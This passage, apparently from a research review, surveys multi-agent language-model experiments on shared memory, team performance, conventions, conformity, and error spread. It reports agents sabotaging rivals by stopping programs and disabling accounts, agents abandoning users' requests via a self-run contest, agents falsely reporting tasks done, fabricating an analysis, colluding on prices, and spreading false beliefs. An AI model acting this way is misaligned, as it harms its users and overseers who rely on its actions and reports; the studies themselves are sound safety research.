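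The agents' recorded reasoning is more informative. In the original main experiment, 381 partners read an entry by another agent. A search of their reasoning found explicit references to another party, such as another worker or process, in only 21 cases. None came from the 100 GPT-6 Astra agents in this group, and 14 came from Claude Haiku 4.5 agents. One of the Haiku agents expected the missing value to be "in the cache from another worker".

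In 20 of the 21 cases, the agent mentioned another party before it had seen any entry from another agent. It must have got the idea from the wording of its task, which referred to a value it didn't have. The researchers decided on this search after they had the results, and recorded reasoning may omit things that influenced an agent. Still, most agents appear to have treated the missing half as a variable to look up, without considering who might have put it there.

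The tasks made the relevant entries easy to find. They named the missing value, and partners usually saved their results under the names in the task. Of the 615 cross-agent reads in the original experiment, 396 used one of these names. In most real projects, agents would have to work out which of many entries was relevant, and an agent that could finish alone would have less reason to look. The experiment also used only four copies of one model and arithmetic that a person could do on paper. It shows that information can pass between agents in this way, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

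Agents that know about one another can behave quite differently. In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) gave the three agents with the decaying store a list of possible collaborators and a tool for sending messages. The agents had no memory between turns, and Jones and Hauert instructed them only to explore, play and continue their work. The agents wrote to each other, divided up roles and built shared fictional worlds. Their messages to named agents were clearly meant for readers, but Jones and Hauert had told them that readers existed.

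Neither experiment shows whether an agent that only suspects other agents are present would leave an entry for them. Abrahamsson and colleagues suggest varying what the writer can know about its readers. For example, researchers could tell some agents that the store is private, tell others that it is shared, and say nothing to the rest. If agents that knew about readers wrote more often or explained their entries more fully, that would be much better evidence of intent.

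### How well the results held up

The second researcher rebuilt the experiment without access to the original system. Before exchanging results, the two sides sent each other digital fingerprints of their files, which would expose any later changes. With the original wording, the rebuilt experiment showed the same broad division between models that shared and models that didn't.

The first author saw some early figures from the rebuilt version before running most of the original trials used in the comparison, although the group had already fixed the instructions and settings. The follow-up experiment kept to the planned order, so its results on private stores and on the advice to check again don't have this problem. Both researchers belong to the same group, so this was not a replication by an outside team.

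Two models gave much weaker results in the rebuilt version. GPT-5.4 mini had cross-agent reads in only 7 of 28 usable worlds, compared with 26 of 49 originally. GPT-5.4 had only one usable world out of 50, too few to estimate anything. Both models often put several actions into one reply, which the software rejected. This problem did not occur in the original version.

The rebuilt version sent its requests through OpenRouter, a service that forwards them to the companies that run the models. The researchers sent the same 50 requests to GPT-5.4 mini by different routes. OpenRouter returned seven or eight replies with several actions, and OpenAI's own service returned none. In one condition of the follow-up experiment, about half of the rejected replies began with an instruction to write to the store. Excluding those agents probably made the model appear less likely to share than it was.

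Before using the original wording, the second researcher tested new wording that told each partner its assignment did not include the other value. Sharing was less common in this test, and GPT-6 Astra achieved joint success in only 13 of 50 worlds. Claude Haiku 4.5 had no usable worlds because it often wrote an explanation before its chosen action, and the software accepted only the action. Several models ran with different reasoning settings, so it is unclear how much of the difference the wording caused.

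The simple count can be very misleading, as GPT-5 nano's results show. With the new wording, it had cross-agent reads in 17 of 50 worlds but no joint successes, and its agents never listed the store. Most of the reads were accidents like the one in the traced world. An agent saved its work under a name such as "calc" or "temp", another agent overwrote it, and the first agent read the replacement when it came back for its own work. The stricter count included only two of the 17 worlds.

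### Separating, naming and logging shared state

Abrahamsson and colleagues warn against treating a model's tendency not to share as a safeguard. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash almost never exchanged results when the store started empty, but they nearly always used results that were already there. In a real system, another program or a different model might supply those results. A small change to the instructions could also make agents check the store again.

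The researchers instead recommend giving each agent a separate store unless sharing is intended. Separate stores would prevent useful exchanges as well as harmful ones, as the private store did in their experiment. If agents are supposed to share, separate areas within the store prevent name clashes. For example, agent 1's answer could be called "agent1/eighth_term" and agent 3's "agent3/eighth_term".

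With a log of who wrote each entry, a program could easily detect when one agent reads another's entry and alert someone if the read was unexpected. It would have to ignore agents returning to names they had used themselves. This check doesn't depend on what agents say about their reasons. Searching their reasoning for explicit references to other agents would have missed all 100 GPT-6 Astra agents that read another agent's entry.

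## Experiments on whether a shared channel makes groups more capable

The Tampere experiment tested whether information passes between agents, not whether a group achieves more than isolated agents. Other researchers have given agents partners and told the agents about them, but few have compared such groups with isolated agents on the same total budget.

### Teams and isolated agents on the same problems

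Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, came closest. Their teams had identical agents with no assigned roles and no leader. The agents shared a folder that held a message log, a list of approaches already claimed and a record of scores. The researchers told them to claim an approach nobody else had taken, publish results with evidence, and adopt a partner's approach only if it was clearly better. Isolated agents had the same model and tools, and could keep private notes in their own working files.

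The largest test used ARC-AGI-3, a set of small grid games that come without instructions. A player must discover the rules and goal by trial and error, and lessons from one level help on the next. Park and colleagues ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 25 games, with 64 solo attempts at each game and 20 attempts by teams of each size. Sonnet 4.6 usually fails these games, which leaves room for communication to help, while newer models do well on them. A game counted as solved if any agent in the group cleared every level.

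| Agents | Games solved by isolated agents | Games solved by a team | Isolated agents needed to match the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% | 13 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 33 |

Every agent had the same allowance of moves, but the teams produced nearly twice as many output tokens as the same number of isolated agents. The teams still had an advantage after accounting for this, because it took 33 isolated agents to match a team of five, and they used 4.9 times as many output tokens as the team. However, output tokens don't include what the agents read, and reading accounts for much of the compute a shared log uses.

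The gains were concentrated in a few games. Teams of five solved only four of the 25 games. On one of them, LP85, all 64 solo attempts failed, while teams of five succeeded 65% of the time. Measured by the furthest level reached, teams of five did better than five isolated agents on 18 games and worse on seven.

A single agent with private notes and a whole group's budget might in theory do as well as the group. Park and colleagues tested this on two games where communication had helped, giving one agent five times the usual number of moves. It never finished SB26, which teams of five solved in 15% of trials, and its success rate on LP85 was at most 10% at any level. When five agents instead had to share the moves normally given to one, they did worse than a single agent with the same total. An agent apparently needs enough budget to find something before sharing can help. Across all the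 games, isolated agents did better than those that shared until each agent had produced roughly 400,000 output tokens.

In a second problem, agents wrote programs that pack irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. Twenty teams of three and 60 single agents worked for three hours each, so both sides had 180 agent-hours. The best team's program filled 94.5% of the space on average, and the best single agent's filled 88.3%. The previous record, 89.4%, also came from agents that shared a memory. Park and colleagues compared the best run on each side, so the result is better evidence about setting records than about typical runs.

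The winning team's log shows how the agents built on each other's work. One agent sent a message proposing to place each piece where it would touch as many occupied squares as possible, but its own version was slow and barely raised the score. A second agent implemented the idea from the message, without reading the first agent's code, and made it fast enough to try every rotation of a piece. A third then also counted contact with the walls of the rectangle.

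The third problem was to shrink a program that recognises handwritten digits while keeping its accuracy at 99.4% or higher. After 96 hours, a team of four agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had got the program down to 1,957 bytes, while the best of four isolated agents had reached 3,160 bytes. Park and colleagues also claim that the team beat the best human solution, which they put at 2,461 bytes, but they produced that figure themselves by compressing a publicly available model.

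### Building on progress that agents can check

Park and colleagues explain these gains with a simple model. Suppose a task consists of *m* improvements that have to come one after another, and let *X*<sub>ij</sub> be the time agent *i* needs for improvement *j*. Isolated agents finish when the fastest of them has made all the improvements. In a team, everyone moves on as soon as anyone makes the next one:

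*T*<sub>isolated</sub> = min<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> *X*<sub>ij</sub>  and  *T*<sub>team</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> min<sub>i</sub> *X*<sub>ij</sub>

The team can never be slower than the isolated agents, because it uses the fastest agent at every stage. This resembles the earlier example of pooled finds, except that the finds now have to come in order. Suppose a task needs ten improvements, each takes an agent one hour on average, and the times follow an exponential distribution, as Park and colleagues assume. A team of five then has about a 99.5% chance of finishing within four hours, compared with about a 4% chance that at least one of five isolated agents does.

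Like the pooling example, the model assumes that reading takes no effort and that agents recognise improvements. It also assumes that they keep searching independently after each success. If the five agents end up following only two separate lines of search, the team's chance of finishing falls to about 28%. If a task has only one checkable stage (*m* = 1), the two formulas give the same time, so the team has no advantage.

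A small test on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks done by typing commands, fits this account. The official check runs only after the agents have finished, and earlier feedback may miss part of what a task requires. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 52.5% of the tasks alone. Two agents working together solved 60.7%, and when two agents worked in isolation, at least one of them succeeded on 62.4%. The pairs differed by only one or two tasks, over a handful of trials. The scoring also favoured the isolated pair, which got credit if either attempt was right, while the team had to submit a single result. A user who cannot tell which of two attempts is right would not get the full 62.4%.

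### Exchanging information and computing with it

For *SILO-BENCH*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 30 tasks in which agents have to share information because no single agent has all the data. They divided each task's data equally among 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 agents, and every agent had to submit the answer for the whole data set. All the agents in a group ran the same model, one of three open-weight models. Depending on the condition, the agents sent direct messages, broadcast to everyone or wrote to shared files.

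The tasks had three levels of difficulty. In the easiest, such as finding the largest number, the agents each work out a partial result and then combine their results. In the middle level, such as computing a running total, an agent mainly needs data from its neighbours. In the hardest, such as sorting a list, any agent may need data from any other. With the strongest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, 62% of answers were correct at the easiest level and 12% at the hardest.

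Isolated agents would have been a pointless baseline, because an agent with a fraction of the data usually cannot know the answer. Zhang and colleagues instead gave all the data to one agent. The preprint of *SILO-BENCH* gives these success rates for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B:

| Agents in the group | Easiest tasks: one agent with all the data | Easiest tasks: group | Hardest tasks: one agent with all the data | Hardest tasks: group |
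|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7% | 82.0% | 80.0% | 41.0% |
| 10 | 76.7% | 51.3% | 60.0% | 9.0% |
| 50 | 33.3% | 18.0% | 26.7% | 0% |
| 100 | 20.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0% |

The single agent did better than the group at every group size. Its success rate also fell as group size increased, because the amount of data grew with the group. A hundred agents had 50 times as much data to process as two, so the groups' falling scores do not by themselves show that large groups coordinate badly. Better evidence is that the groups fell further behind the single agent as they grew. On the hardest tasks, two agents succeeded about half as often as the single agent, and 50 agents never succeeded.

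The agents communicated readily. When they had to find the largest number, they usually sent their results to one agent, although nobody had assigned it to collect them. But on the hardest tasks, relying on one collector hurt performance because that agent had too much data to process.

Zhang and colleagues also examined about 300 runs to find out what went wrong. A run could fail in more than one way. In 37% of them, agents submitted too early, in one case after hearing from 28 of 100 agents. In 30%, the agents disagreed, as when a group of 100 submitted 12 different answers to one calculation. In 29%, an agent calculated the wrong answer even though the log showed that it had received all the data. These last failures show most clearly that exchanging information is different from computing with it, because more communication could not have prevented them.

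All three models did better with direct messages than with shared files. Results were mixed when shared files were compared with broadcasts. DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded 32% of the time with files and 40% with broadcasts, but the other two models did slightly better with files. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that shared files generally do worse than broadcasts.

### Joint decisions and the size of the group

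Two agents that share findings can still both act on the same one, for example by each cancelling and rebooking a customer's flight. In the system *CoAct* describes, agents search and calculate independently and post short messages to a shared memory, but they choose an action together before any of them changes a shared or outside system.

In tests on mathematics, web research, financial analysis and user assistance, CoAct did better than a single agent, parallel agents that did not communicate, and agents that discussed freely. It also used messages more efficiently than the agents that discussed freely. But adding agents beyond a small team sometimes failed to help, as did switching to a stronger model.

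Results from two other systems suggest that better organisation can make groups more efficient. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*, Mao, Gu and colleagues (2026) replaced a lead agent with a task queue and a shared record of findings, and they report faster and more accurate work on long tasks. *Before the Pull Request* (2026) reports that a shared log reduced duplicate and conflicting work among coding agents. Neither result shows how large a group can usefully become.

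### Measuring synergy

A higher score does not show whether a group's members complemented one another or merely made more attempts. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tried to measure this directly with a guessing game in which the agents exchange no messages. Each agent names a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target. They do better if some change their numbers a lot and others keep theirs the same.

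The measure uses mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let *V*<sub>t</sub> be the group's error in round *t*, and let *X*<sub>k,t</sub> be how far agent *k*'s guess was from an equal share of the target. Riedl's basic score is

*S* = *I*(*V*<sub>t</sub>; *V*<sub>t+1</sub>) − Σ<sub>k</sub> *I*(*X*<sub>k,t</sub>; *V*<sub>t+1</sub>)

The first term measures how well the group's current error predicts its next error. The second adds up how well each agent's guess alone predicts the group's next error. A positive score means the group's current error contains predictive information that the agents' guesses, taken one at a time, do not.

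For example, suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 at random, and the group's next state depends only on whether their choices match. Knowing one choice doesn't help predict the next state, but knowing both determines it, so *S* is one bit. If instead the agents always make the same choice, and that choice determines the next state, knowing either agent's choice provides the full bit. The sum counts that bit twice, so *S* is minus one. The score can therefore miss synergy in a group whose members also duplicate each other, so Riedl added a test on pairs that separates shared information from synergy.

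Riedl ran 200 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The first contained only the rules, the second also gave each agent a personality and background, and the third added an instruction to think about what other agents might do. Pooled across groups, the data showed signs of synergy with all three prompts. The finding depends on the pooled tests, because only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the usual 5% significance threshold on the basic score, which is no more than chance would produce.

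The prompts changed how the agents behaved towards one another. Giving them personalities made them settle into more distinct patterns of guessing. With the added instruction, they differed even more, and the guesses of three agents taken together helped predict the group's next error. But the success rate did not differ significantly between the prompts. Synergy alone did not predict success either, but it was associated with success when the agents' guesses also overlapped in information, which Riedl interprets as a sign that they were pursuing a common goal.

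Group size had a clearer effect. In an earlier series with 3 to 15 agents, each additional member lowered the odds of success by about 8%. If that rate holds across the range, the odds for 15 agents are a little over a third of those for three. Riedl did not compare groups with single agents. A single agent would find the game easy because it could halve the remaining range with each guess. The measure can show that a group is more than a collection of separate agents, but not that using a group was worthwhile.

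### Skill at a task and skill with a partner

A model that works well alone can coordinate poorly with others. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi et al., 2026) tested 13 models in ALEM, a survival game in which agents gather materials, make tools and fight. The game scores ordinary progress separately from jobs that require several agents to act at the same moment or one agent to finish what another has begun.

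At the hardest setting, teams of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 13.8% of the available reward for ordinary progress and 17.5% of the reward for coordination. GPT-5.4 teams earned nearly as much for ordinary progress (11.8%) but only 4.2% for coordination. Gemma-4-26B, a much smaller open model, did better than GPT-5.4 at coordination. GPT-5.4's agents traded more than any others but revived fallen teammates only about half as often as Gemini's did.

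Tessera and colleagues found that communication contributed more to coordination than memory or reasoning did. Explicit rules also helped. Gemma-4-31B earned 0.7% of the coordination reward when it was given only the basic rules of the game, and 8.8% when it was also given the coordination rules and cues about particular jobs. Mixed-model teams made more ordinary progress than single-model teams but coordinated less well. The study compared models with one another and with specially trained agents, so it does not show whether a team achieves more than isolated agents on the same budget.

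Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, studied why partners fail when they cannot talk beforehand. In one of their games, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which guarantees a total of 5. She can also switch a light on or off without losing points, but the pair have not agreed which animal the light stands for. Using the light earns more on average than the guaranteed 5 points only if Bob reads it correctly more than 75% of the time.

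Gemini 3 Pro always used a lit lamp to mean "cat", so it coordinated well with its own copies. GPT-5.2 took a lit lamp to mean "dog" and called this the natural reading, so the two models failed to coordinate with each other. Abrahamsson and colleagues conclude that leading models coordinate well with their own copies. That holds for Gemini 3 Pro in this game, but GPT-5.2 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast often failed with their own copies in seven of nine games.

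Telling the agents that their partner was a copy made matters worse. GPT-5.2 had removed the wall in about 75% of cases. When told it was playing with a copy, it did so in only about 5%, and otherwise turned the light on regardless of the animal, so the light carried no information. Copies may share habits without being able to predict them. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) reports more favourable results, with models often matching or exceeding people at choosing the same option without talking. Their success depended on whether the option that stood out to them suited the task.

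Hayler and colleagues improved play by giving both agents a short written principle against relying on arbitrary conventions. The agents then consistently removed the wall. The principle reduced failures in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2, but it also made agents too cautious in games where they could have developed a convention as they played. With a shared store, agents could instead write a single entry explaining what the light means, which would make the free signal safe to use.

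### Text and internal states

Agents usually write to one another in ordinary language. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* that ordinary language is poorly suited to how language models work. A model works internally with long lists of numbers, and turning them into a sentence discards information. Different internal states can produce the same sentence, so the receiver cannot recover the original. Zhou and colleagues expect the errors to accumulate over many exchanges and the agents' understanding to diverge. This argument is theoretical and does not establish how much the lost information matters for a given task.

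Text also takes time and tokens to write and read, and allowing more of it does not always help. In *CollabSim*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) had agents trade goods under different limits on their messages. Agents running Claude 4.6 Sonnet earned more under tighter limits, with each of two sets of instructions. Earnings with GPT-5.5 did not change, and results for two open models were mixed.

In LatentMAS, agents pass their internal states to one another instead of text. This could preserve detail that a sentence would lose. A fair evaluation would need a comparison with text on an equal budget and Zhang and Emu's control, in which the internal states come from a different problem.

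A person can read a written note and notice a false claim or an unapproved plan, but cannot interpret a model's internal states, which are lists of numbers, without special analysis. Other models may not be able to use these states either, because their internal numbers are organised differently. This is a serious drawback for a persistent store, since a later run may use a newer model than the one that left the entry.

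### Why the results disagree

The studies ask different questions, and only some include isolated agents.

| Study | Agents in a group | Compared with | Did the group do better than isolated agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, ARC-AGI-3 | 3 and 5 | Isolated agents; one agent with the whole budget | Yes, if each agent had enough budget |
| Park and colleagues, Terminal-Bench | 2 | Two isolated agents | No |
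| *CoAct* | Small teams and larger ones | One agent; parallel agents without communication | Yes, but not more so with every added agent |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2 to 100 | One agent with all the data | Not tested; the single agent won |
| Riedl | 3 to 15 | Groups with other prompts | Not tested |
| Tessera and colleagues | Small teams | Other models and trained agents | Not tested |
| Hayler and colleagues | 2 | Pairs of the same or different models | Not tested |

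Much of the disagreement comes from how the tasks are structured. In the packing problem, one agent's good idea improves everybody's work, and the others can ignore the rest of the log. In a distributed sort, each agent needs nearly everything the others have, and one missing or misread entry makes the answer wrong. The reading required therefore grows much faster with group size in the sort, and a hundred agents that each hold a small piece of one list are much harder to coordinate than five agents that each understand the whole problem.

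The strength of the model also matters. Weak models fail to combine what they receive, as GPT-OSS-120B's results suggest, but a model that can solve a task alone has little to gain from partners. Park and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues (2025), who found that groups help most when a task divides cleanly into parts, and that the benefit shrinks as the model becomes stronger relative to the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 may have been in a favourable middle range on ARC-AGI-3, where it could make progress on a game but rarely finish one. Newer models may not gain as much on the same games, though they may gain in a similar way on harder problems.

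Finally, a group can achieve more simply by doing more work. Park and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment in which coordinating agents found more software vulnerabilities than isolated ones, but also used more tokens and searched more widely. In the area both groups searched, they used about the same number of tokens per vulnerability. Communication may have helped the agents spread out, but there was no clear sign that it made the search itself more efficient.

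## Experiments on conventions, conformity and the spread of errors

A group of agents can fail even when each agent responds sensibly to what it knows. The agents may all make the same choice when they need to make different ones, or agree on a wrong answer because each gives too much weight to the others' answers. Tests of single agents can miss these failures, so researchers have to test groups.

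### Agreeing on a name

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied how agents form a convention using the naming game, in which players earn points for choosing the same name as their partner. Each group had 24 agents running the same model, with ten letters of the alphabet as the possible names.

For each interaction, the software picked two agents at random, and each chose a letter without seeing the other's choice. Both agents gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see a record of its own last five interactions, including its partners' choices. The instructions described only a game between two players, so no agent had a reason to seek agreement across the whole group.

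At first, paired agents rarely chose the same letter. Agents usually kept a letter after a match and switched after a mismatch, so letters that became slightly more common matched more often and spread. With three of the four models, groups agreed on a single letter by the 15th round. Groups running Llama 2, the least advanced model, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups with 26 letters to choose from.

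### A biased group of unbiased agents

Any letter would have worked equally well, yet groups settled on some letters much more often than others, partly because agents already had preferences. With the whole alphabet available, most agents chose A before they had any experience of the game, and their groups then settled on A. But Ashery and colleagues also found group preferences in models that showed no preference when tested alone.

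To find the cause, they reduced the game to two letters, Q and M. Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is not significantly different from half. After one interaction, agents kept their letter 99.4% of the time if they had matched their partner and switched 97.3% of the time if they had not. Overall, agents still chose M about half the time.

A preference for M appeared at the third choice. Agents that had tried each letter once and failed to match both times returned to M 84.8% of the time if they had started with M, but returned to Q only 45.1% of the time if they had started with Q. An agent with no preference between the letters would return to its first letter equally often in both cases. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, the share choosing M rose to 56.3%. Choosing M then produced more matches, which gave other agents more reason to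 choose it.

Someone who tested these agents only before they played would have found no bias. A preference for one letter is harmless, but Ashery and colleagues want researchers to test whether the same process affects norms about gender or race.

### How many agents can overturn a convention

Once a group agreed on a letter, it normally kept using it indefinitely. Ashery and colleagues then added a "committed minority" of agents that always chose the other letter. They looked for the smallest share of such agents that could make the whole group switch.

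The share of committed agents needed to change a group's convention depended heavily on the model and the letter. One case with Llama 3 needed only 2%, which is a single agent in a group of 48, while one case with Llama 2 needed 67%. Groups were harder to move away from a letter they tended to favour than towards it. Llama 3.1 groups that started in agreement on the less favoured letter switched without any committed agents. Earlier experiments with people had found a threshold of about 25%.

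These thresholds may not apply to a shared store. The agents remembered at most five interactions, so a few meetings with committed agents could replace most of an agent's memory. A persistent record would preserve evidence of the old convention for longer, which might make that convention harder to overturn. But a committed agent could post entries that the whole group would read, instead of influencing one partner at a time.

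### Copies that make the same choice

Copies of one model may agree too readily. In a test described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their separate versions of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another test, a group of agents was free to build anything impressive, and over half of them chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could talk to one another.

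When every agent makes the same choice, the group can exhaust a shared resource, as in Hardin's tragedy of the commons. Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that requested a place in the queue 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted only 117 jobs. Anthropic suggests that a central forum where agents agree on rules might help, but expects the result to depend on the agents' instructions and their willingness to cooperate.

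In a larger test, groups of 10 to 80 agents had a forum and 12 hours to build a fantasy game, but the forum did not guarantee good teamwork. In the groups of 80, agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 code changes and those running Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but they merged few. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents running two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, merged most of their changes, but largely because each agent worked on its own files. Only agents running Sonnet 5 merged a large share of their changes while also doing substantial work on shared files. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were poor.

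### Groups that ignore what one member knows

A group can also agree on a wrong answer even when its members together have all the facts needed for the right one. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Suppose four agents have to choose between two job candidates. All four know the same three points in favour of the first candidate, and each also knows a different point in favour of the second. Each agent prefers the first candidate because it knows three points for the first and only one for the second, although the group as a whole knows four points for the second.

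Anthropic gave groups of four agents choices of this kind, with 400 trials per model. Groups running Mythos 5 voted for the better option in about 85% of trials, while groups running the other models did so in 17% to 36%. If a majority requires at least three votes, four agents voting at random would pick the better option about 31% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the failure came from how the agents shared and weighed information. Anthropic compares this to human groups, whose members often fail to mention a fact that only they know, or drop it once the others seem to agree.

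Huang and colleagues found a similar problem when they simulated 15 kinds of group failure. In two of the simulations, social pressure overrode a procedure meant to protect the decision. In one, agents that deliberated by broadcasting their views tended towards the majority position, even when the moderator had started out opposed to it. In the other, later agents followed an agent that appeared to have authority, even when this meant dropping a plan that met the required standards.

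In another Anthropic test, an agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of Sonnet models on the route decisions fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. An agent has to doubt an unreliable scout but listen to a colleague who alone knows a decisive fact, so a general instruction to trust others more or less would improve one result and worsen the other.

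### Alliances and clashing instructions

Some groups had members with conflicting interests. In one of Huang and colleagues' simulations, agents A, B and C shared one computer processor. Each had a job with a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage. The first 20 hours of processor time cost $30 an hour, and later hours cost $150. Each agent started with $180, exactly enough for the first stage at the low price, and earned $500 for completing it. An agent that finished a stage went to the back of the queue but could move another agent to the front.

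Agent A used this power in four of six trials, only to help C. Agent C moved A forward in four trials and B in two. When the move was free, the processor typically served A, C, A and C, which used up all 20 cheap hours. A and C completed their jobs, while B could not afford even its first stage. In some trials, A described C as an ally in its recorded reasoning.

Huang and colleagues count this as a failure because two agents monopolised the cheap hours. The alliance was unfair to B, but it completed two jobs, while the ordinary queue would have completed none. Three first stages would have used 18 of the cheap hours, and no agent could then have paid $600 for its second stage. An $80 fee for each move reduced monopolisation, but C then typically finished only its first stage, and the number of completed jobs fell from two to one. Huang and colleagues also observed sellers that kept prices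 high without instructions to do so, and Anthropic found the same in its own pricing game.

Anthropic created a more direct conflict by telling three agents on the same server to convert the same program, each to a different programming language. Each instruction was reasonable on its own, but no agent could fully carry it out unless the others gave up theirs. The agents did not know about each other at first. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs for each model. With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage the others' work, for example by stopping their programs or disabling their accounts.

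Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent forcing the others out, or did not end at all. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although in some an agent had first locked the others out. Agents often arranged truces through notes and messages attached to code changes, using the same shared files they had used to fight. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a speed contest between the three languages, and the losers abandoned what their users had asked for. The truce ended the sabotage, but the agents had made a decision that belonged to their users.

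All the agents in Anthropic's tests ran on its own Claude models. The company expects agents in ordinary use to behave less uniformly because they will have different histories and come from different developers.

### Errors in persistent memory

If agents have persistent memory, a mistake in one task can affect many later ones. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes six agents that ran continuously in February 2026, each with its own virtual machine and email account. The agents talked to people and to one another on Discord, a chat service. Each agent could edit its own memory files, including its operating instructions, and the software placed these files in its context at every turn. For two weeks, 20 researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail.

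Shapira and colleagues report that unsafe practices spread between agents and that agents shared defamatory claims. In several cases, an agent reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed that it had not. On a shared task board, such a report could stop other agents from doing the work. An agent could also use the editable files to turn advice from a conversation into an instruction that it would read at every later turn.

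The study shows that these failures can happen, but not how often. The researchers looked for individual examples, and people initiated most of the agents' actions. Untrusted people also had direct access to the agents, against the software's security recommendations. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effects of memory from those of messaging, or show whether bad practices would spread among agents that nobody was trying to mislead.

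*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar problem in personal assistants. An agent that accepts a user's claim too readily may save it as a fact and rely on it in later conversations. If the agent saves the claim in a shared store, other agents may rely on it too. The agents that communicated through OpenAI's package cache also invented conventions and came to share a false belief.

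### What survives when entries disappear

Deleting old entries does not necessarily remove the ideas in them. In the experiment by Jones and Hauert, the software gradually corrupted the letters and digits in stored text and deleted each entry after about 16 cycles. The agents had no memory of their own, so an idea could last much longer than that only if agents kept reading it and writing it down again, or if it was in an entry's name, which did not decay while the entry lasted.

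Jones and Hauert ran ten groups of agents for 100 cycles each and looked for terms that agents used at least ten times over at least 20 cycles, with no gap longer than ten cycles. Many names that the agents invented for their fictional worlds met this test, and some lasted for almost the whole run. Invented words usually disappeared sooner.

The groups also managed the decay differently. Some kept adding to a few large entries, so 38% to 52% of the stored text they read was corrupted. Others wrote new entries each cycle and read them in the next, which kept the corrupted share between 5% and 18%. Jones and Hauert did not run groups without decay, so they cannot say whether decay caused the agents to develop a lasting culture.

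The experiment did not measure how long errors survive, because a fictional place name is neither true nor false. But an entry survived because agents rewrote it, and they could preserve a plausible mistake in the same way. An expiry date would remove the original entry but not the copies.

New agents can also adopt practices they could not have developed themselves. *GlossoGen* (2026) reports that agents invented languages and passed some of them on to new agents, including agents that could not construct such a language alone. *TerraLingua* (2026) traced the descent of artifacts that agents left in a simulated world, and found that agents repeatedly extended what others had made. A language model estimated these lines of descent, so some may be wrong.

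Devices can keep working without the agents that made them. Envisioning (2026), an online technology glossary, describes SwarmWorld, a simulation by Pal, Wang and Buehler in which hundreds of initially identical agents design devices and write programs to control them. According to the glossary's entry *persistent artifact*, the researchers then removed all the agents, and what the agents had built continued to work under new disturbances. This test cannot show how faults spread, because no agents were left to copy them.

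### Vetting entries before agents share them

*Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent's memory should be reviewed before it is shared. An agent would submit the memory with evidence, and a person or an agreed procedure would accept or reject it. Automated tests could decide when quality is easy to measure, while a person could judge questions such as whether a lesson is sound. Agents would keep other memories private, partly so that specialised agents did not all become alike. If an accepted memory later proved wrong, a correction would replace it, but the old version would stay on record.

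Cuadros and colleagues describe a system that works this way. Before the reviews began, three false but plausible entries stayed in an automatic memory file until an audit found them. Nobody had counted the total number of entries, so the error rate is unknown. After the reviews began, an agent made up an analysis of a source it had not read. The operator recorded the failure and approved a rule that agents should abstain rather than make things up. Reviewing memories had not prevented the failure, but it helped turn it into guidance for other agents.

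These observations come from a single system, with no comparison to show whether reviews reduced its errors. Cuadros and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a controlled test of unreviewed, automatically selected and human-approved memory on the same tasks. *Instant Software Factories* (2026) proposes a related safeguard for coding agents, a shared board combined with a check before code is merged, but describes the feasibility of its overall set-up as an untested hypothesis. In Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities, 45 agents checked each other's findings and a separate agent made the final decisions, but Anthropic did not compare this with a group that had no review.

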